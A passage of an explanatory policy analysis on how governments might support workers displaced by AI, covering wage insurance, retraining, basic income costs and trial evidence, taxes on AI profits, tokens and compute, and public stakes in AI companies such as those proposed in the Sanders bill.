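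The best American evidence comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by Hyman, Kovak and Leive. The trade program offered wage insurance only to people aged 50 or over, so the paper compares displaced workers just above that age with those just below it. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue together covered the program's cost.

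Results in Canada and Germany were weaker, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a Canadian experiment in the 1990s, researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer got a few more people into work early on but hardly reduced unemployment claims. Germany offered older workers half the difference in take-home pay between their old and new jobs. Few used it, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment.

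The Canadian trial is a reason not to expect wage insurance to pay for itself, since its terms were more generous than the American ones. The American result is strong evidence for people of about 50 who lost jobs to trade, but weaker evidence for a 24-year-old programmer. Wage insurance also depends on there being another job to take. For people who find one, it is useful even if it doesn't speed up the search, because it gives their households time to adjust to a lower income.

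### Which training works?

The evidence for retraining is mixed, though politicians of both parties like it. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 people at 16 sites either to the main federal training program or to a group that could not join it. Adults who got in earned modestly more, but young people gained nothing. A later national experiment on the program's successor found modest gains from career counseling and help with job searches. Offering people money for training as well did not raise their earnings within 30 months.

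"Sectoral" programs, which train people for specific employers and industries, have done better. They find out what local employers need, screen applicants, teach the skills and help people get hired. Katz and colleagues (2020) reviewed randomized trials and found that these programs raised earnings by more than a tenth, and by about a third in the best programs. Participants gained mostly by moving into better-paid jobs rather than by working longer hours.

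The screening excludes some of the people who most need help. These programs are also small and depend on employers with vacancies, so a government couldn't expand them quickly when a trigger switched on. If a region trained 50,000 people for 5,000 open jobs, most of them wouldn't get one, however good the course was. OpenAI's vouchers could reach many people quickly, but a voucher that pays for any course looks more like the general retraining that has done less well. Building up sectoral programs during Tier 1, as Anthropic proposes, would be better than waiting for a crisis.

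### Portable benefits and jobs in care

Losing a job in the United States often means losing health insurance. The bookkeeper could usually keep her employer's plan for 18 months, but would have to pay the whole premium herself. At 2025 prices, that is nearly $800 a month for one person, or about 40% of an unemployment benefit of $450 a week.

OpenAI's portable benefits would be personal accounts for health care, retirement savings and training. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that this idea is about twenty years old and has little to do with superintelligence. The accounts could still help people change jobs or start a business without risking their health cover. However, the bookkeeper could keep her account after leaving her job and have nobody paying into it. Until OpenAI says who would contribute for people without an employer, the proposal is mainly for people who move from one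 job to another.

OpenAI's plan for more jobs in care and education includes training for displaced workers and better pay. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes a "family benefit" that people caring for relatives could combine with part-time work or study. Anthropic would pay displaced workers more if they took jobs in fields with shortages, including care. Representative Greg Casar has proposed taxing AI use to fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, childcare and eldercare if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

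Low pay is the obvious difficulty. A typical American home health aide earned about $35,000 in 2024, so the bookkeeper would lose $25,000 a year by taking that job, and wage insurance would cover at most half of the loss for a limited time. Crews objects to steering displaced people into a "pedicure-and-backrub economy" and adds that AI may automate many care jobs too. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* objects that the government would take money from AI companies and use it to pay displaced workers to care for people, in a closed loop without a real economy.

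That last criticism is too harsh. A nurse paid by the government still treats patients, just as a public school teacher still teaches children. Such jobs do depend on the public wanting more human care than it gets now, as it clearly does in eldercare, and on taxes covering wages that people would accept. Someone who enjoyed keeping accounts may also make a poor carer, and poor carers can do a lot of harm.

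### Would temporary benefits become permanent?

Congress has temporarily extended unemployment benefits in nine periods of high unemployment since 1958, and all of those extensions ended. This history suggests that the extra benefits would phase out too, although Crews doubts it because government programs rarely do. Ending help too early has been at least as common a problem as failing to end it. In 2021, for example, about half the states stopped paying at least some federal pandemic benefits before the benefits expired.

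His objection is stronger for other parts of the package. Colleges that receive training vouchers and companies that receive tax credits can organize to keep them, whereas unemployed people eventually find jobs and stop lobbying. A law could therefore give the vouchers and credits a fixed end date as well as a trigger. It could also shorten unemployment benefits by a few weeks at a time as unemployment fell, so that nobody lost half a year of support because the rate fell from 8.5% to 8.4%.

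### Who would control the threshold?

Small changes to a trigger can matter more than the size of the benefit. In the 2007–09 example, a 6.5% threshold would have triggered extra benefits for five and a half years, and a 10% threshold for three months. Politicians who wanted to look generous without spending much could promise a large package and set a threshold the country would almost never reach. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* also predicts that industry representatives will dispute the numbers, for example by arguing that displacement is temporary.

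Congress could write the formula into law and leave the calculation to an independent statistical agency. That would help, but a president might still fire the agency's head, as President Trump did at the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Using several measures, including states' own records of unemployment claims, would make it harder for one official to stop the payments. Data from AI companies could fill some gaps, but it shouldn't determine when benefits start if the same companies have to pay for them.

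With an automatic trigger, opponents would have to pass a law to stop benefits, whereas today supporters have to pass one to start them. This would give unemployed people a considerable advantage when Congress is divided, although Congress could still change the law later.

### What if the jobs don't come back?

All of these payments except fast cash are designed for people who will eventually work again. Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for a job, training prepares them for one, and wage insurance starts only when they find one. If superintelligence could do nearly all work for less than a human wage, these payments would mostly postpone poverty. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages fall by about 85%, which would cut the bookkeeper's pay from $60,000 to $9,000 a year. Wage insurance that covered half of her loss would pay $25,500 a year, so she would reach the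 $10,000 limit in less than five months.

Marinescu therefore distinguishes two safety nets, one for short-lived unemployment and one for lasting job scarcity. The first should insure people's incomes and help them change jobs. Skipping it just because the second might become necessary would be a mistake, since nobody knows yet which problem AI will cause and most people who lose jobs today still find others.

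It is hard to know when to switch. Unemployment of 12% looks the same in its first year whether or not jobs will return. A better sign would be employment that stayed low for several years while output kept growing, because in an ordinary recession both fall and later recover. But a 52-week extension would run out long before that evidence was clear, so an adaptive safety net for superintelligence would need a payment with no fixed end date for people who had used up everything else. Anthropic's monthly payments in Tier 2 come closest, and they could grow into a basic income if the jobs never returned.

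## What would a basic income cost, and which taxes could pay for it?

Anthropic's Amodei suggests a basic income only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. In that case, he expects a significant fraction of the labor force to need long-term income support, which governments could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic is more hesitant in its framework, writing that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third tier, where a basic income is one of the candidates.

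None of the eleven economic ideas in OpenAI's April paper is a basic income. The closest are emergency cash, which would stop when the job market recovered, and payments from the Public Wealth Fund, which would depend on how much the fund earned. With a basic income, people would know how much to expect each month and could plan around it.

### The cost of $1,000 a month

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost

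12 × $1,000 × 270 million = $3.24 trillion a year

or about 11% of GDP. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payments would use up 62% of its revenue before it paid for anything else. Dynan and colleagues considered $15,000 a year for every person, slightly less than the poverty line for someone living alone. That would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

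Even so, $1,000 a month isn't much to live on. It would replace a fifth of the bookkeeper's old $60,000 salary. Unemployment benefits of $450 a week come to $23,400 a year, so she would lose about half her income when she moved from those benefits to the basic income. Paying every adult $23,400 a year would cost $6.3 trillion, more than all federal revenue.

These totals exaggerate the burden on taxpayers as a group, because most of them would get a payment too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put personal income at about 80% of GDP, so an extra flat tax of about 14% on that income would cover the $3.24 trillion. If nobody changed how much they earned, the result would be:

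| Yearly income | Extra tax | Basic income | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $60,000 | $8,400 | $12,000 | +$3,600 |
| $85,700 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $28,000 | $12,000 | −$16,000 |

Some supporters would abolish existing benefits to save money. But those benefits go mainly to people who are old, disabled, poor or raising children, while a basic income goes to everyone. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues found that the switch would move money toward childless, working-age people without disabilities. Unless the government spent much more in total, people who now depend on benefits would lose out.

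A government would also have to decide how the payment should grow. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy and suggests linking it to total output. If output doubled and the payment stayed at $12,000, the cost would fall from 11% of GDP to 5.5%, but recipients would fall far behind everyone else. Linking the payment to output would prevent that, but the cost would then stay at 11% of GDP however much the economy grew.

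### What recipients did with the money

The most detailed American evidence comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month as the control group. Household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

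Recipients' labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower than the control group's, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners reduced their work by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,800 lower, and each dollar of aid reduced the household's other income by about 28 cents.

Supporters of basic income hope that people will use the security to find better jobs, retrain or start businesses. Vivalt and colleagues found little sign of this. Recipients' periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the average of 7.8 months, but the extra time didn't lead to better jobs. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to have started one. The payments had no significant effect on education overall, although the estimated effects were larger for younger people. Recipients spent most of the time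 they gained on leisure.

Recipients spent nearly all of the money, mainly on everyday goods and services. Stress and food insecurity fell significantly in the first year, but these effects faded in the second and third, according to OpenResearch findings quoted by Futurism. Physical health didn't improve, according to a companion paper quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*. OpenResearch points out that cash alone can't fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

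The trial was not a failure, since people on low incomes bought more and had more free time, and the drop in work was moderate. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that this drop reduced tax revenue only slightly. But the results are a reason not to promise that a basic income will pay for itself by making people healthier or more productive.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a smaller employment gap of about two percentage points in the second and third years. Vivalt and colleagues also used employers' reports to state unemployment offices, which appear to show a larger effect than the surveys alone. According to *Key Findings*, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients during the trial, but it also rose from 59% to 74% in the control group as the country recovered from the pandemic, so the increase can't be credited to the payments.

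*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, in part because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programs it counted. The review includes randomized trials, but also weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Without a comparison group, an increase like that could come from a recovering economy.

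Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which provides evidence on the effects of a universal and permanent payment. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states chosen to resemble it. The study found no effect on employment, though the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Women accounted for much of the increase, according to Chicago Booth's *Universal Basic Income Isn’t a Magic Bullet but It’s a Start*.

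Jones and Marinescu think some people worked less, but others found jobs because Alaskans spent their dividends locally. A national basic income might not have the same effect. Alaska's money comes from oil, whereas a national program would tax some Americans to pay others, and those taxed would have less to spend. The dividend is also small, at $1,606 in 2019, less than a seventh of $12,000.

### Why trials say little about a world with few jobs

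People in all of these studies could choose whether to work. The trials tested whether cash would make them choose not to, which matters because a country produces less when fewer people work. As with longer unemployment benefits, people choosing not to work would matter less if jobs were permanently scarce.

The trials also provide little evidence about living on the payment alone. Most OpenResearch recipients had earnings as well, so they could use the extra $1,000 for a car repair or a better apartment, while someone with no prospect of a job would need it for food and rent every month.

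Pilots are also too small to show what would happen to prices. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid out $481 million in total. A national program at $1,000 a month would pay that much every 80 minutes. A landlord has little reason to raise the rent because one tenant is in a pilot, but might raise it knowing that every tenant has another $1,000 a month. Any increase would be smaller where builders are free to add housing.

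### Why the tax base could shrink when people need it most

Individual income taxes bring in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, and both come mostly from wages. If an employer replaces a bookkeeper with software, the government loses the tax on her salary and starts paying her benefits. It gains some tax on the employer's higher profits, but usually at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of households pay 25.9% of their income in federal taxes on average, but would pay only about 15% on additional capital income from AI.

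In the 15% estimate, about half of the new capital income would come from investments that earn just enough to attract funding, which the tax code treats generously, taxing them at roughly 10%. The other half would come from existing assets and unusually high profits, on which corporate and capital gains taxes together take about 28%. The average is 19%, and subtracting four percentage points for evasion gives 15%.

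Higher taxes on wages could make up the difference only for a while. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a fraction of GDP:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax reduces their take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, an illustrative value, the limits are:

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise |
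|---|---|---|
| 60% (today) | 77% | 46% of GDP |
| 45.2% (Anthropic's extreme scenario) | 82% | 37% of GDP |
| 20% | 91% | 18% of GDP |
| 5% | 98% | 5% of GDP |

No sensible government would charge these rates, but they show where the limit is. Federal, state and local taxes together are now about 25% of GDP. If workers received only 20% of national income, even a 91% tax on wages wouldn't pay for today's government, let alone a basic income.

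As with wages, a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money. If prices and wages in public services stayed low, the government could afford more than before. But it would have to support far more people, who would compare their incomes with other incomes in a rapidly growing economy.

### Would economic growth pay for it?

Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity." Dynan and colleagues tested a milder version of this idea in July 2026, using Congressional Budget Office projections. The office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. In the paper's four scenarios, AI makes productivity grow faster than the office projects, and Congress doesn't change its policies.

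| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Workers who lose out on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136% of GDP |
| 2. Inequality grows | 0.5 points a year | None | The richest fifth | 126% of GDP |
| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | 2% | The richest fifth | About 126% of GDP |
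| 4. Capital wins | 1 point a year | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126% of GDP |

In all four scenarios, debt would be lower than now forecast but higher than it is today. In the first, it would be 39 percentage points below the forecast. About 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only two come from higher tax revenue. Social Security payments to people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that some of this saving may not happen, because Congress has usually kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

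Their suggested responses accumulate from one scenario to the next:

- **Everyone gains.** Congress decides whether to let public services and benefits fall behind private incomes or to raise spending and cut taxes.
- **Inequality grows.** It could also tax the rich more and expand benefits for poorer people, or offer everyone free services such as preschool and care for the elderly.
- **Jobs disappear and new ones emerge.** Displaced workers would need longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance and training.
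- **Capital wins.** The government could add a basic income, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of businesses and measures to create jobs.

The fourth scenario is the closest to what superintelligence might bring. GDP is 35% higher than it would otherwise be, and none of the increase goes to workers. People who keep their jobs gain only from some improvement in public services, and those who lose their jobs are probably poorer. The economy grows by about twice as much as in the second scenario, but debt falls by the same 49 percentage points because the government taxes capital lightly. If the extra income went to both workers and owners in the richest fifth, debt would fall by 94 points.

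The saving of 49% of GDP builds up over three decades, and a basic income that cost 11% of GDP a year would use it up in less than five years. Growth would help pay for the program only if the government also taxed the new income more heavily.

The fourth scenario is also a weak case for paying everyone. Six percent of the labor force is about 10 million people, and giving each $12,000 a year would cost roughly $120 billion, about 4 percent of the cost of a basic income. Unemployment would be only two percentage points higher than without AI, since most of the people without jobs would have stopped looking. Anthropic would not yet consider a basic income at that level of unemployment. A universal payment makes more sense when so many people lack work that checking who qualifies saves little money, or when officials can no longer tell who could have found a job.

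Dynan and colleagues suggest several ways to create jobs instead. In the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about three million people, out of a labor force of about 50 million. Construction now requires too much skill and machinery to employ people on that scale again, so they favor jobs caring for children and the elderly. Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ, but Social Security would then need other funding. The government could also lower the retirement age, but this would open up jobs only if younger people could do the retirees' work.

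If Congress waits to see which scenario arrives, owners of capital might by then have enough political influence to block higher taxes. Dynan and colleagues therefore see advantages in starting some policies on a small scale now, or in passing laws that take effect automatically if capital's share of income rises past a set level.

### Which taxes would work best?

Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes on capital by whether they fall on the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile, or on rents, which are any returns above that. Suppose investors will build a data center only if it earns 8% a year. If it earns 30%, the government can take half of the extra 22 percentage points and they will still build it, because they keep 19%. If it earns exactly 8%, a 25% tax on the whole return leaves them 6%, and they will put their money elsewhere.

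| Tax | What the government taxes | Effect on incentives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | The profit when an owner sells an asset | Owners put off selling | Heirs can escape the tax on earlier gains |
| Corporate income | Company profits | Modest for ordinary investment, because companies can deduct many costs | Companies can move profits abroad on paper |
| Consumption | What people spend | Little effect on saving | Evasion, and little revenue from rich people who spend little |
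| Automated labor | Machines or software that replace workers | Companies keep more staff and invest less in machines | Nobody can easily say what counts as a replacement |
| Tokens | The output of AI models | Companies use less AI | Falling prices shrink the revenue |
| Computing power | Chips and data centers | Companies build fewer of them | Companies can build in another country |

**Capital gains.** An AI founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no capital gains tax until selling them. If the founder dies first, the heirs can sell without paying tax on that rise. Dynan and colleagues estimate that delayed sales and this inheritance rule reduce the effective rate for the richest fifth to about 9%. Raising the official rate gives owners more reason to wait, so the inheritance rule should end first. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, would combine that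 change with higher corporate and top income tax rates.

**Corporate income.** This tax already exists and falls largely on rents, because companies can deduct interest and much of the cost of new equipment. But it raised only about $450 billion in 2025. If profits stayed the same, returning the rate from 21% to its former 35% would raise at most another $300 billion, about 9% of the cost of the basic income. AI would have to increase profits enormously for this tax to pay for the rest.

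*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge only on the rents of large companies that earn substantial income from AI. The surcharge would apply only when too little of the gain was reaching workers, and the money would go to low-wealth workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The government wouldn't have to decide which tasks a machine had taken over, but it would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from AI. A bank or retailer that used AI in every department might not know that figure itself.

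Korinek and Lockwood favor taxes on consumption, such as a value-added tax, while AI is replacing labor and people still do most of the spending. A consumption tax at a constant rate falls on both wages and existing wealth without rewarding people for spending sooner. With a 25% tax, someone with $1 million can buy $800,000 worth of goods today. If she invests the money until it doubles, she can buy $1.6 million worth, so she loses a fifth of her purchasing power either way.

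A consumption tax would be hard on poor people, who spend nearly all they have, but an equal payment to everyone would more than make up for that. Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a rate of 16.5% would pay for the $12,000 basic income. Real consumption taxes usually exempt some goods and services, and if half of spending were exempt, the rate would have to be 33%. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of 37.5%. Adding the basic income would raise that to about 54%, which would give people a strong incentive to trade in cash or do more at home, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a taxed dishwasher.

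**Automated labor.** A "robot tax" is meant to replace the tax revenue lost when machines replace workers, but taxing the machines at the payroll tax rate could recover only a small part of it. The bookkeeper and her employer together owed 15.3% of her $60,000 salary in payroll taxes, or $9,180 a year. If her employer replaces her with an AI subscription that costs $2,400, the same rate on the subscription raises $367. Most of the lost income has become higher profits or lower prices, so the government has to look for revenue there.

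A government could charge more by basing a robot tax on the salary a company no longer pays, for example to a bookkeeper, but then someone would have to prove that software replaced her. A new company that never employed a bookkeeper would owe nothing and could undercut her old employer. A robot tax might still be useful for slowing automation. Korinek and Lockwood cite research showing that such taxes can encourage inventions that help workers instead of replacing them. That stops working once AI does nearly everything better than people, because few inventions would then make people's work valuable.

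**Tokens and computing power.** Tokens are easier to count than lost jobs because AI companies already bill for them. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumers' use of tokens but exempt businesses' use, as a value-added tax does. Otherwise, a company would pay tax on the AI it used to design a medicine, and patients would pay more for the medicine as a result. A tax on computing power has the same problem at an earlier stage of production, because it raises the price of chips whatever they are used to make.

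Falling prices make a token tax hard to set. GPT-5.6 Luna's price cut lowered the cost of the token allowance described earlier from about $2 per million tokens to $0.40. A fixed tax of $0.20 per million tokens would have risen from 10% of the price to 50%. A percentage tax would avoid that jump, but its revenue would have fallen by 80% unless people used more AI.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, when AI systems control their own resources and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Human spending might then be too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to raise enough, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly. They compare setting the rate to deciding how much of a forest to cut each year. In their simplest model, the best tax is about 4% of the capital a year, which matches how much less people value having something next year than having it now.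 With other plausible assumptions, including growth of 20% a year, it is about 11%. Either rate would be far too high a tax on ordinary investment today.

Before Korinek joined Anthropic, he held an unpaid seat on its Economic Advisory Council, as Brookings disclosed on its page for *Public finance in the age of AI*. His and Lockwood's preference for consumption taxes follows from standard economic theory, but AI companies would also pay less under those taxes than under a tax on computing power.

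### Could AI profits pay for it on their own?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, modeled a payment of $12,000 a year funded only by the returns to automation. In the model, the government's revenue as a fraction of GDP is

public capture × (1 − cost share) × capital share

Nayebi sets public capture, the fraction of the returns that the government gets through taxes or ownership, at 14.5%, based on what American companies actually pay in federal income tax. The cost share, which covers running the AI and complying with regulations, is set at 60%. The model also includes the capital share, which is the fraction of GDP that goes to the owners of automated capital. It assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that no new kinds of work appear. Under these assumptions, AI would need to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as they are today to fund a basic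 income. If the government captured a third of the returns, 3.2 times would be enough.

The formula doesn't support the 5.6-fold threshold. With those inputs, the government collects 5.8% of capital income (14.5% × 40%). To raise 11% of GDP, capital income would have to be 190% of GDP, which is impossible. Even if owners received everything the economy produced, the tax would cover only about half the cost. At current tax rates and Nayebi's assumed costs, AI profits could never fund $1,000 a month, however capable the technology became.

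If the government captured a third of the returns, it could fund the basic income only if owners received 83% of GDP. If running AI cost almost nothing, the required share would be only 33%, which is less than owners receive today. A smaller payment of about $5,500 a year, or 5% of GDP, is also more realistic. It would require owners to receive 38% of GDP if the government captured a third of the returns and costs stayed at 60%.

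Nayebi's model leaves out how companies would respond to higher taxes, so even these figures may be optimistic. It also shows a conflict between taxing AI companies and making them compete. When a few companies dominate, they earn larger profits, which gives the government more to tax, but their customers pay higher prices. More competition would reduce the money available for a basic income, but people would get some of the benefit directly through cheaper products.

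### Would higher taxes drive AI abroad or slow it down?

Capital can move, and Dynan and colleagues accept that a country raising taxes alone would collect less and lose more growth than one acting with others. The size of this problem depends on the tax. Corporate profits are the easiest to shift, because an AI company can assign its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country without moving any engineers. It can also avoid a tax on computing power by building its next data center abroad. But it can't move its American customers, so a consumption tax applies wherever the company is based. Land can't move either, and the United States taxes its citizens' capital gains even if they live abroad.

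International agreements on minimum taxes make it less profitable to shift income on paper to low-tax countries. Governments could also withhold tax from payments that domestic customers make to foreign AI suppliers. These measures would help, but countries that want data centers have a reason to offer exemptions. Basing a permanent monthly payment mainly on corporate profits would still be risky.

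The second common objection is that taxing AI would delay useful inventions. This is a strong argument against taxing the tokens and chips that businesses use, and a weaker one against taxing rents or consumers' spending. But rents are hard to identify in practice. An investor who backs ten AI companies may lose everything on nine and make a fortune on the tenth. A tax that treats the whole fortune as a rent would make it unprofitable to back any of them, unless the investor could deduct the losses.

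Amodei argues that powerful AI could make growth so strong that sharing the gains becomes a bigger problem than encouraging growth. If he is right, a country could then accept a tax that slowed growth a little. His argument doesn't yet justify the same tax in 2026, because the growth he expects hasn't arrived.

### Can cash replace a job?

A job also gives people company, a routine and a sense that others need them. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67% said a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal payment when asked how people should get an income in such a future. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's well-being more than cash alone did. Two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without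 pay.

Amodei agrees that meaning matters more than money but doubts that policy can provide it directly. Public jobs could provide some meaning if the work were useful. A job that exists only to keep someone busy would be a poor substitute, and the person doing it would probably know the work wasn't needed.

A government could instead pay the basic income only to people who work or volunteer. According to research cited by Korinek and Lockwood, this would be justified only if work benefited other people, for example by making society more stable, or benefited the workers themselves in ways they tend to overlook, such as by giving structure to their days. Otherwise, people would be better off choosing for themselves whether to work. The requirement would also cut off people who couldn't find paid or volunteer work, even though the payment is meant for them.

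Part of the harm of unemployment may come from being out of work when everyone else has a job. Researchers in Germany found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. Their neighbors no longer expected them to work. If superintelligence left most adults without jobs, the same might happen to younger people, but nobody has been able to test that, and a 30-year-old faces many more years without work than a pensioner.

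## Should the public own a share of AI companies?

A 21% tax on profits already gives the government 21 cents of each dollar of a company's taxable profit, but no vote on how the company is run. If the public owned shares, it could vote, and it would also gain when the company became more valuable without reporting a profit.

That difference matters for AI companies because investors value them mainly for what they may earn later. Suppose a company's value rises from $100 billion to $200 billion while it loses money. It owes no corporate income tax, and its founders owe no capital gains tax until they sell. A public fund with 5% of the shares immediately gains $5 billion on paper. If the fund owns part of the parent company, it also has a claim on profits earned in every country, so assigning patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country would not reduce its share.

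Shares can also insure people against losing wages to AI. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than without AI, and total capital income is 81.4% higher. A bookkeeper on $60,000 would lose $6,900 a year. If her investment income rose by 81.4%, it would cover that loss only if she already received about $8,500 a year, which would take about $170,000 in savings earning 5%. She would probably need more, because some of the extra capital income would come from new data centers rather than higher returns on existing assets. Few bookkeepers have savings like that, so supporters of public ownership want to give people capital before AI makes it more valuable.

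Senator Sanders also makes a moral argument in his bill, whose findings describe AI as "a public resource" because it learned from books, songs, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations. This is a reason to pay the public something, but it doesn't show why the share should be half rather than 5% or 80%. AI companies' value also comes from chips, engineers and investors' money.

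### Who would hold the shares?

| Design | Source of the shares or money | Who would hold them | Who would vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | 2.5% of large companies' value each year, in shares, plus a land tax in cash | Adult citizens | Not specified |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI) | Undecided | A national fund | Not specified |
| Reported OpenAI stake | A gift of 5% of OpenAI and, ideally, of its rivals | A special fund or personal accounts | Undecided |
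| Capital accounts (Anthropic) | Deposits by government or companies | Individuals | Individuals or their fund managers |
| S. 4825 (Sanders) | 50% of each AI company, in new shares | A federal fund | A federal commission |

The public's stake under Altman's 2021 levy would have started small and grown each year. If companies had paid the levy in new shares, existing owners would have kept 97.5% of their stake each year, and the public would have owned about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 27. The levy would have applied to all large companies, so the public would have gained even if most of the profit from AI went to banks and retailers that used it.

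OpenAI has discussed giving the government a much smaller stake, 5%. Two years of Altman's levy would have transferred almost as much of the company. The government would pay nothing for the shares, which would go into a new public vehicle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI suggested that each leading American developer give 5% to a fund modeled on Alaska's, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Industry supporters have talked about stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Altman told Sanders in June that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%, Fortune (2026) reported.

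Altman's first idea was to combine Alaska's fund with Trump Accounts, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 as investment accounts for children. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. Until the child turns 18, the money has to stay in low-cost funds that track an index of American shares.

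Under those rules, an account can't hold shares in a single company, so Congress would have to change them before the accounts could receive OpenAI's gift. If it did, and divided the 5% among the country's roughly 73 million children, each child would get shares worth about $580, but the bookkeeper would get nothing unless she had children.

Anthropic wants accounts for adults too. Axios quotes its call for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. "Pre-distributive" means people receive the assets early and own the gains as they arise, instead of waiting for the government to tax and redistribute them. This is why Anthropic would expand the accounts at 5% unemployment, when few people need help yet.

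Capital accounts take a long time to grow. At 5% a year above inflation, a $1,000 deposit becomes about $2,400 after 18 years and $24,000 after 65. Withdrawing 5% of that larger balance each year would provide $1,200. At the same rate, a basic income of $12,000 a year would require $240,000 per person. The accounts could supplement other support for today's children, but they couldn't replace a middle-aged worker's salary soon unless the deposits were very large.

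An ordinary index fund already gives people a large investment in AI. In an August 2026 analysis of public stakes in AI companies, the Congressional Research Service found that eight large technology companies with significant AI businesses made up more than 40% of the S&P 500's value. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, but by August both had filed confidentially to list their shares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Once they join the main indexes, millions of people with pensions will own a little of them without any new law, but people without savings will not.

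### The Sanders bill, clause by clause

**Which companies pay.** The bill before the U.S. Congress would tax any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts revenue from four kinds of business: large AI data centers, the chips and other hardware used in them, AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and advanced robots. Both Nvidia and OpenAI would have to pay. A tractor company that sold enough self-driving machines probably would too, because the definition of robotics includes any machine that uses AI to do commercial work partly on its own. In its critique *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also expects the tax to reach well beyond the leading AI companies.

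A company would pay by creating new shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 shares outstanding would issue 100 more, as the American Action Forum explains. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. No company rule or shareholder vote could prevent this. A company that paid too little would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%.

Under the bill, the government would get half of each class of shares, which matters because some classes carry more votes. Anthropic has considered "super-voting" shares for its founders, including Amodei, who owns about 2% of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If founders held 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carried ten votes instead of one, they would have 100 of the 190 votes. A gift of ordinary shares equal to 5% of the company would then give the government less than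 3% of the votes, while half of each class would give it half of the votes.

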